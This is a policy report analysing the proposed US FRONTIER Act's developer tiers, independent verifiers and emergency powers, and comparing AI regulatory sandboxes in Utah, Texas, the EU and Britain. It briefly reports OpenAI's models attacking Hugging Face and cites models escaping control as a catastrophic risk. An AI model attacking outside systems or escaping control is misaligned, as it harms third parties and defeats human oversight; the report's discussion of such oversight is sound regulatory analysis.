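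The sponsors took only seven weeks to turn part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, into a bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Progress then slowed. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the July text was still the only complete version. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

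### Three tiers

The lowest tier depends on computing power alone, and the upper two add tests of revenue and spending. Both money tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. These are the tiers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
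| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report risks from internal use every three months; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

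Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The safety framework is the company's written plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out serious harmful acts without human oversight, or escaping control.

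The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every audit. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's other safety measures are good enough.

The bill bars a large developer from building or running a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but it gives the government no power to reject a complete one. This is registration under the definitions used for other AI proposals, and no tier has to wait for a license.

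### Three firms

Three hypothetical firms show how the tests work. The first is an established lab that has spent $60 billion on AI in three years and earned $40 billion. It counts as a very large developer and has every duty in the table.

The second firm has raised money from investors to do research. It has spent $3 billion in three years and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but earned only $10 million. Because its revenue is below $50 million, it isn't a large developer and doesn't need a safety framework, an auditor or a registration, whatever its model can do.

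If this firm keeps the model for its own use, it doesn't even have to publish a report on it, because a developer must publish one only when it makes a model available to others. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, such as theft of the model or loss of control over it, but the government would receive no regular account of the risks from its internal work. A lab controlled by a rich parent company would count the parent's revenue, so this gap mainly benefits independent labs.

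Revenue is a reasonable guide to how many customers a model might harm, but a poor guide to the dangers of a model that escapes during testing or is stolen. A firm without revenue can also afford an audit if investors have given it billions of dollars. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 avoids the problem by covering any developer that meets either a revenue test or a spending test. The simplest fix to the FRONTIER Act would be to drop the revenue test for the large tier.

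The third firm has spent $2 billion and earned $900 million, $600 million of it in the past year. Its best model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 10 percent below the threshold, so the firm has no duties under the Act. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total, so another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training would bring it into the large tier. Computing used by the finished model to answer questions doesn't count, however much it improves the answers. As with the old weight limit for light-sport aircraft, a developer has a reason to stop just short of the threshold.

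Firms much smaller than any of these could reach the compute line. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A newcomer could therefore cross the line by spending a seventh of the amount that defines a large developer, and its only regular duties would be to report on its models and on any serious incidents.

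### The cost of compliance

No one appears to have published an estimate of the cost of complying with the FRONTIER Act. The closest official figures come from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. It estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

A company that has just become a large developer has spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. Half a million dollars is 0.15 percent of that. But a frontier developer's framework covers harder problems than a quality management system, and an auditor with the right expertise will be expensive, so the table uses a much higher assumed cost of $10 million a year for each firm.

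| Firm | Average AI spending per year | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest large developer | $333 million | 3.0% |
| The $3 billion lab, if the Act covered it | $1 billion | 1.0% |
| Smallest very large developer | $3.3 billion | 0.3% |
| The $60 billion lab | $20 billion | 0.05% |

Much of the cost is fixed, so the burden still falls as a firm grows, but 3 percent of spending is unlikely to keep a firm out of the market. Unlike type certification, the FRONTIER Act also lets a company sell without waiting for approval.

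Penalties weigh more heavily on smaller firms. A developer that breaks the reporting or auditing rules can owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year could therefore cost $365 million, which is more than the smallest large developer spends on AI in a year but 11 percent of what the smallest very large one spends. These are maximums, and a court would probably fine a small firm less for an honest mistake. The risk still gives a small firm more reason to pay for legal advice, a cost the table leaves out.

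The framework's required contents may also favor established companies. A developer must explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practices, and the largest labs developed many of those. A newcomer with a different approach to safety might have to justify it at length, much as the maker of a novel aircraft has to propose its own means of compliance under Part 23.

### Emergency orders and a threshold that only rises

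The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers all three tiers, so the government could suspend the $3 billion lab's model even though the lab has few other duties. It could not suspend or restrict the third firm's model, because that model falls below the compute threshold.

The first order is provisional and lasts up to 45 days. The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding, and each renewal requires a new finding. A model could therefore be unavailable for 135 days before any renewal. Courts could not intervene until the final order, except on constitutional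 claims. Meanwhile, an established lab could keep selling its other models, but a start-up might have no other model to sell.

In return, developers would get some protection against improvised restrictions. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. If the government had cited such a risk to justify its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, it would have had to follow the procedure and publish the final order.

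The Act lets the new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, objects to the ban on lowering the compute threshold. The under secretary must also consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which usually let developers do more with less computing. If the number of operations needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. The under secretary might conclude that such a model is dangerous but have no power to lower the threshold to cover it.

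The one-way rule protects small firms from an official who wants to expand the law's reach, and Congress could still lower the thresholds itself. But Congress moves slowly, while the bill requires the under secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years. A power to cover a particular model below the thresholds after published tests showed it was dangerous would be narrower than lowering them for everyone.

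### State laws and the European Union

The federal tiers borrow from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law. In the European Union, the AI Act's tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" depends on the model, not the developer's revenue.

| Law | Compute line | Size test for the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
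|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Not enacted |

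Illinois lawmakers had already passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, when the federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's deadline is 72 hours. A lab that had spent $3 billion and earned $200 million a year would not be a large developer under either law. The June draft of the federal bill would also have excluded it, because the draft set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to a news report on ArcaMax. The July version, the FRONTIER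 Act, has a much lower revenue threshold and covers more firms, including this lab.

The EU rule would cover all three invented firms once they put their models on the European market. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate it, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite the computing used. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk after considering its abilities and reach, and can raise or lower the threshold. These provisions close two gaps in the FRONTIER Act, but a small firm with one efficient model may have the same legal duties as a very large company.

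The federal bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan names all three state laws as targets. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had warned that the June draft could override the same laws. The sponsors narrowed this part of the bill after that draft. States could still protect children, enforce consumer protection rules against businesses that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

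OpenAI proposed in June that Congress copy the main state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal is weak evidence of entrenchment, because a start-up with two lawyers may benefit even more than OpenAI from a single set of rules.

The stronger objection concerns safety. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told ArcaMax that the June draft should protect people at least as much as the state laws it would replace. The July bill addresses part of his complaint by leaving states free to legislate on child safety. But if a federal office enforces the new law poorly, states will have less power to compensate, although their attorneys general could sue over violations of the federal rules.

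Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill has no way for whistleblowers to report violations. Employees could report critical safety incidents through a confidential channel open to the public, but that channel doesn't cover other violations, and the bill doesn't protect employees from retaliation. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper. Those protections would matter most at a firm like the $3 billion lab, where no outsider regularly looks at its work.

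### How the verifiers would work

An organization that wants to be an IVO would apply to the under secretary for a license and submit a plan. The plan must explain which tests and methods the organization will use, how it will keep them current, how it will recommend corrections and why its staff are qualified. To grant the license, the under secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

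Every very large developer would then choose a licensed IVO and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on it. The public would get a redacted copy. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

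The IVO applies an unusual standard, under which a developer's safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. If it produces $5 billion in benefits, it passes, even if the people who benefit aren't the people at risk. The safety target for airliners, by contrast, doesn't allow a more useful airplane to crash more often. IVOs could also reach very different answers, because nobody can reliably estimate a new model's benefits or its catastrophic risk.

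An unfavorable report would not automatically stop the model. The bill penalizes a developer that hides information or fails to respond, but it sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice. Later regulations might require corrections in some cases. Except in an emergency, the IVO's main influence would come from publicity and the government's attention. An FAA finding that a design doesn't comply, by contrast, keeps the airplane off the market.

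The bill leaves IVO payment mostly to later regulations, though the developer would presumably pay the fees because it hires the IVO. For the annual auditor, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. It doesn't repeat those bans for IVOs, even though they judge the harder question. The under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding sources.

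Disclosure may not be enough, because IVOs would have so few clients. If five very large developers hired three IVOs, at least one IVO would have only one client, and losing that client would end its assessment business. The bill doesn't stop a developer from changing IVOs after a bad report, though it requires the Government Accountability Office to study the market every year, including barriers to entry and threats to independence.

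An IVO can lose its license if it breaks its own plan or loses its independence, or if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. It can defend itself on the last point by showing that it found the fault and the developer ignored its advice, which gives it a reason to report faults in writing.

Lawsuits would put little additional pressure on IVOs. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity has a practical purpose, since few insurers would cover a small organization against billions of dollars in claims. It doesn't protect the developer, but it mostly frees IVOs from the threat of lawsuits, an incentive for care that helped get the Beech Bonanza's tail fixed.

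### Boeing's delegated checks on the 737 MAX

The best-known failure of delegated safety checks is the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the airplane's nose down. Boeing had sought an amended type certificate, so the FAA reviewed changes to a 1960s design.

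The FAA had long let Boeing employees make many of the findings that a type certificate requires. These employees represented the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

During that time, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. The first version could move the horizontal tail surface by about 0.6 degrees, and the final version by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

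The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that important information had stayed inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without reason, and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the agency did not hear of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

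One official review, by a committee the transportation secretary appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should keep it, with improvements. The FAA could hardly have done all the work with its own staff. In December 2020, Congress tightened the system by requiring the FAA to approve the people who act for it and by restricting delegation for critical new design features. The FAA had already taken over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019, and it let Boeing resume some of that work in September 2025.

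An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's representatives. Its staff would work for an organization separate from the developer, the government could revoke its license, and its reports would go to officials without passing through the developer's managers. An evaluator who found something like the 2012 simulator result would be legally required to report it if it showed a material weakness.

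But the bill requires the developer to provide access "upon request," and an IVO can't request the results of a test it doesn't know about. It could also miss changes to a model. Engineers who had formed their view of MCAS from an earlier version didn't notice when Boeing expanded it, and AI developers update their models far more often than Boeing changes an airplane. The FRONTIER Act makes a developer publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but it doesn't expressly require the company to tell the IVO about every significant internal change, a duty that would add only a small burden.

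An IVO could also face financial pressure. Boeing's representatives depended on the company for their salaries, and an IVO with one or two clients would depend on those clients almost as much. The government could reduce this dependence by collecting fees from very large developers and assigning an IVO to each, so that a company could neither choose nor dismiss its evaluator.

### Who would supervise the verifiers

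The group Fathom has promoted independent verification. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a Fathom member, argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. The article describes the June draft as building on a model Fathom developed, so the group has a stake in the idea, but its description of the problem is largely right. Private evaluators could also pay more than the government does and adopt new tests without waiting for a federal rule.

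Other supporters value the whole package more than the IVOs alone. According to a press release in the archive Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though Bullock saw flaws in it. Trahan announced in another release there that the consumer group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after the sponsors responded to the group's criticisms of the draft.

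The more serious doubt is whether the government could supervise the IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the new office will be unprepared and short of resources. The office would have only 180 days to write rules for frameworks, for IVO licenses and for deciding which changes to a model are substantial.

The closest existing agency doesn't inspire much confidence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the small federal center that tests AI models had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. An under secretary in the same position could license weak IVOs or put political pressure on good ones. The largest developers would then appear to have the government's approval, with little assurance that their systems were safe. Smaller rivals below the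 top tier would be spared the cost, but could find it harder to win cautious customers without that approval.

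## AI sandboxes and research exemptions

A small AI firm not subject to the heaviest duties still has to convince customers and investors that its product is safe, and a regulatory sandbox lets it build a record under official supervision. Sandboxes differ widely in how much they relax the rules. Utah suspends licensing rules for particular companies, the European Union mainly promises not to fine participants, and Britain's scheme so far only gives advice. The best-documented sandboxes, in Spain and Utah, have admitted about 20 products in total.

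### From application to exit report

Utah's legislature created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company seeking regulatory relief first tells the office what its product does, who would use it and which state rule is the obstacle. If the product is medical, outside clinicians and the relevant licensing boards review the proposal, and most applicants have to revise it several times. The company also provides a demonstration version for officials to attack, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

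The company then signs an agreement with the office and the agency that regulates its field. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* explains that the agreement must state which rule will change and how, and limit the number and type of users. It must also set out the safeguards, the disclosures to users and the reports that officials will audit. A test can last 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months each.

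Nolla Health's agreement lets its software prescribe acne creams to adults, including patients who have never had a prescription for them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes on its own and a physician checks its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians approve each prescription. The software must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time before the company can apply for lighter review. A severe adverse event returns every case to physician review.

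Like Phase I flight testing, this exposes few people to risk while the product is new. A Utah company needs official approval to advance, though, which an amateur builder does not.

The EU scheme ends with an exit report that records what the firm did, the results and the lessons, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, the bodies that later assess the product must take a good report into account, which should speed up the assessment.

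Participants generally remain liable for harm. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, they are liable to third parties for damage the experiment causes, but are protected from fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Utah requires medical companies to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and requires a licensed physician's name on every prescription. The Texas sandbox law stops the state from punishing a participant for breaking a waived rule. It doesn't block private lawsuits or require insurance, so an injured customer could win a case against a start-up that can't pay.

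### What each scheme waives

| Scheme | What it relaxes | Longest test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | Fines, for firms that follow the plan | Set for each project | Due in every country by August 2, 2027; Spain's has hosted 12 systems |
| EU real-world testing | The ban on using a high-risk system before it complies | 6 months, plus 6 more | Available for more products since August 2026 |
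| Utah | One or more named state rules | 12 months, plus two extensions | At least seven companies since 2024 |
| Texas | State licenses and many other state rules | 36 months, extendable | In force since January 2026; no known private participants |
| SANDBOX Act | Federal rules | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Not enacted |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Nothing yet | Not announced | Advisory version launched in June 2026 |

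The EU originally gave member states until August 2026 to have a sandbox running. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments, moved the deadline to August 2, 2027, according to a European Parliament summary. The amendments also delayed the rules that firms would use the sandboxes to prepare for. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, now begin on December 2, 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have only four months to help firms prepare. Authorities can't fine anyone for breaching those duties before then, so for now the protection from fines offers little benefit and the main reason to join is the advice. Article 59 does relax one rule by letting participants reuse personal data to develop certain systems in the public interest.

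*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, identifies Spain as the most advanced country in setting up a sandbox. Spain's opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In August 2025, five other countries were building theirs and 16 had not announced any plans. Marcelin warns that authorities with unequal resources may run sandboxes that differ in strictness, and that firms may choose the easiest. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that the sandboxes will easily attract companies.

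A European firm can also test a high-risk system on the public without joining a sandbox. Article 60 requires it to submit a plan to the authorities. In countries that allow tacit approval, it may begin testing if the authorities haven't answered within 30 days. The firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and Article 61 requires participants' informed consent. Until 2026 this route covered only stand-alone systems. The omnibus opened it to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Council of the EU, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives August 2, 2026, as the date the change took effect.

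Utah waives more than the EU does, but for very few firms. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* names two early participants, ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions. The office's list of clinical pilots adds Doctronic, Legion Health, August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. August AI and Expect Fitness, which designs pelvic floor exercises, had not begun by early October 2026. All seven are specialist health companies rather than large technology firms or hospital chains. However, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two established providers, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's effort.

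A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might also count as a medical device that needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission. Utah can't settle that question through its agreements. In 2026 the Utah Legislature also passed *H.B. 320*, which defines a milder "joint interpretation agreement" that clarifies how a rule applies to an AI product without setting the rule aside. That may be enough for a start-up whose main problem is uncertainty.

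Texas wrote a broader waiver. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, an approved firm can operate without a state license or registration for up to three years, or longer if officials find good cause. The state can't waive its core prohibitions on harmful uses of AI. Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and complaints. The program has been slow to start. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the state was still waiting for appointments to the sandbox's advisory council. The six agencies in that report are using a separate public-sector sandbox.

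Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, S. 2750, would extend the sandbox idea to federal rules. Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, report that the bill would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in charge of applications. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, an applicant would explain the benefits, the foreseeable risks and its plan for reducing them, tell the public that it was in the sandbox, and report any harm within 72 hours. Cruz said the bill would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, to build, to compete." Each waiver would last up to two years, but renewals could extend it to ten, which is long for a test. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*, the bill went to Cruz's own Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it in September 2025. It had not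 advanced by May 2026.

Britain has promised more than it has delivered. Its AI Growth Lab began as a plan to relax rules, and techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* notes that ministers asked how to make successful changes permanent. That plan needs an act of Parliament. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*, a minister said in March 2026 that the government intended to propose one. Meanwhile, the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* announced a version in which four regulators will advise companies on how existing rules apply to them, without changing any legal requirements. This could still save entrants some money, since they would otherwise have to ask each regulator separately or pay a law firm for its opinion.

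### How much a small trial can show

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. It asks patients about their medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). In the first phase, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacist.

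The original agreement let the company move beyond that phase after 250 renewals in total. The agreement covered 192 drugs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), so 250 renewals would have averaged about 1.3 per drug, and the company could have qualified without renewing many of them at all. The office now requires 250 renewals in each group of drugs before that group can advance. It also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

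Even 250 renewals in one group give limited assurance. If a trial of *n* independent cases produces no serious errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1.2 percent for 250 cases. At that rate, a company handling 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 serious errors, even after an error-free trial. Nolla's 500 patients would lower the upper limit to 0.6 percent. Small trials are good at finding common faults, but monitoring has to continue afterward to find rare ones.

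Agreement with physicians is also an awkward measure. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its software's recommendations. The rest could be dangerous mistakes, harmless differences of opinion, or cases where the software was right. A regulator would want to know whether patients do better or worse than under ordinary care, which would require a comparison group.

The January 2026 launch of Doctronic's pilot surprised Utah's medical licensing board, which called in April for the state to halt the pilot. The state refused. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office to review proposals. The board's members know more about prescribing than the office does, though supporters of market entry might discount their objections because the board licenses the people with whom the software competes. The weakness of the original 250-renewal rule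 suggests that outside criticism was useful.

### What the financial sandboxes achieved

Most of the evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016. It received 69 applications for the first round, and 18 firms tested products. The FCA later reported that at least 40 percent of the first-round firms that completed their tests had received investment during or after them. That figure is weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because many promising start-ups raise money without one.

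Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, tried to isolate the effect of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox on funding. Because the FCA admitted firms in successive groups, the researchers could compare how much money firms raised before and after entry with the funding of firms that had not entered over the same period. Entry raised the amount of capital by about 15 percent and the probability of raising any by about 50 percent, so a firm with a 10 percent chance of finding an investor in a given period would have about a 15 percent chance after entry. Participants were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

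This design controls for permanent differences between firms, such as a better founding team, but can't fully control for timing. A firm may apply when its product is nearly ready, which is also when investors become interested, and the FCA admits only firms that are ready to test. Some of the 15 percent may therefore reflect which firms the FCA admitted and when it admitted them.

From 2016, Australia's financial sandbox let start-ups test some services without a license just by notifying the regulator, but for no more than 12 months and 100 retail customers. Only a handful of companies used it in the first few years, which suggests that even a waiver open to everyone can be too narrow to help many of them. The government widened it in 2020.

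Entrants seem to have gained more than incumbents from the British scheme. Cornelli and colleagues found a larger effect among smaller and younger firms, about which investors know least. Established banks, including HSBC and Lloyds, also joined the first round, but neither of those two needed a sandbox to attract capital. Whether entrants gained as a group is less clear, because investors may have funded participants instead of equally good firms that the FCA rejected. Marcelin mentions studies in which sandboxes raised overall venture investment in financial technology. That would be stronger evidence that entrants gained as a group, but governments may be more likely to open a sandbox where the industry is already growing.

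None of these results measures safety. A firm that raises more money and survives longer may still sell a harmful product, so the financial evidence supports the claim that sandboxes help newcomers but not that they make experiments safer.

### Favoritism, large firms and wasted experiments

Critics worry about the same 15 percent that supporters count as a success, because if investors treat admission as a mark of quality, an official who picks participants also steers capital. Utah says participation is neither an endorsement nor an approval, and Britain says much the same about its lab. But Nolla announced regulatory authorization for its software in a press release, and ASCO AI in Oncology, a medical news site, reported that the company had "received regulatory approval." Investors are unlikely to pay more attention to the disclaimers.

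If officials and outside clinicians test a product thoroughly, investors who rely on their judgment learn something true about it. The process is more likely to be unfair when admission depends on connections or the cost of applying. Utah requires applicants to show that they have enough money to meet their obligations, which protects patients but favors firms that already have backers. The law firm Ogletree Deakins also notes the administrative burden of joining the Texas program, although the Texas law assigns its advisory council to watch for rules that fall hardest on small innovators.

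The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports Utah's approach, accepts that company-by-company waivers risk preferential treatment and don't scale. It argues that the office's broad authority makes it harder for incumbents to lobby against reforms than when a legislature considers them one at a time. As results come in, the foundation would replace individual waivers with performance benchmarks that any company could meet, which would make the sandbox more like the light-sport category. This is the best answer to the charge of favoritism, but the companies already in the sandbox will know most about the benchmarks when they are written.

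Large firms can also use schemes meant for small ones. The EU gives priority to small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 employees), which can normally use national sandboxes for free. The omnibus extends special support to small mid-caps (fewer than 750 employees), as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Headcount is a weak test in this industry, since a lab with 200 employees can have billions of dollars from investors. In Britain, the companies that welcomed the Growth Lab included Shoosmiths, a long-established law firm, as well as the start-up Genie AI.

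Admitting incumbents to a sandbox can help, because they have many customers, so their tests produce evidence faster, and because start-ups often need a bank or hospital as a partner. It does the most harm when places are scarce, since officials who spend months on a large firm's application have less time for a small one's. Publishing the size of every applicant, including those turned down, would show whether large firms are crowding out small ones. None of the AI schemes appears to have published this.

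A sandbox may also grant waivers without producing any lessons. Utah has the strongest safeguards against this because it publishes its agreements and sends the legislature a report every year. The change to Doctronic's terms shows that officials can correct a test while it is running. Permanent rules that changed because of a test are harder to find. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, after its agreement with ElizaChat but less than a year after creating the office, so results from the pilot can't have contributed much. In Spain, the authority drew on its early experience to write compliance guidelines, published in December 2025, that firms outside the sandbox can also use. In Texas, the department must report each year on the overall results and recommend changes to the law, but it must also protect participants' trade secrets, so rivals may learn little.

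Defenders can reply that waiting also does harm. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and Legion Health's pilot renews prescriptions for such patients. A sandbox that helps some of them could be worthwhile even if the law never changes. In that case, though, it would be a small exemption for a few companies, and the office should judge it by what happened to patients.

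### The EU's research and open-source exemptions

The AI Act also has exemptions that require no application. They are broader than any sandbox because they cover every developer whose work fits the definition.

| Exemption | What the Act leaves out | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Systems and models built and used only for research | When someone uses them for another purpose |
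| Development before release | Research, testing and development | At release, first use, or testing in real-world conditions |
| Open-source systems | Most duties | If the system is high-risk, has a prohibited use, or falls under the transparency rules |
| Open-source general-purpose models | Technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model | If the model poses systemic risk |

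Suppose a start-up builds software that ranks job applicants. While its engineers train the software and test it on old applications, the Act's requirements don't apply, though privacy law does. Testing it on current applicants falls outside this exemption and requires a real-world testing plan or a place in a sandbox. Releasing the software under an open license wouldn't exempt it either, because hiring tools are high-risk and the open-source exemption excludes them.

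To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. An exempt developer still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. If a model exceeds the EU's compute threshold, its developer normally has the same duties whether the model is open or closed.

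These exemptions depend on the work or the license, not the firm's size, so a student and a trillion-dollar company get the same relief for a small open model. The exemptions therefore do little to offset an incumbent's advantages, but they do help newcomers start, because newcomers don't need a lawyer to apply or an official to choose them. They also help indirectly, since a start-up can build on an open model instead of paying to train its own.

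### Applications, not frontier models

None of the AI sandboxes is designed for testing a frontier model. Utah's pilots cover particular health products, and Britain's lab begins with legal services. The Texas law and the SANDBOX Act are broad enough to admit a frontier developer, but neither Texas nor the federal government requires a license to train or release a model, so the two measures have little to waive.

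The EU's sandboxes are for AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to open a sandbox for the whole Union and gives smaller firms priority. According to the Council of the EU's text, however, this sandbox is for systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. A start-up that builds on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox. The Union-level sandbox will therefore suit large developers and the few small firms that train general-purpose models to compete with them.

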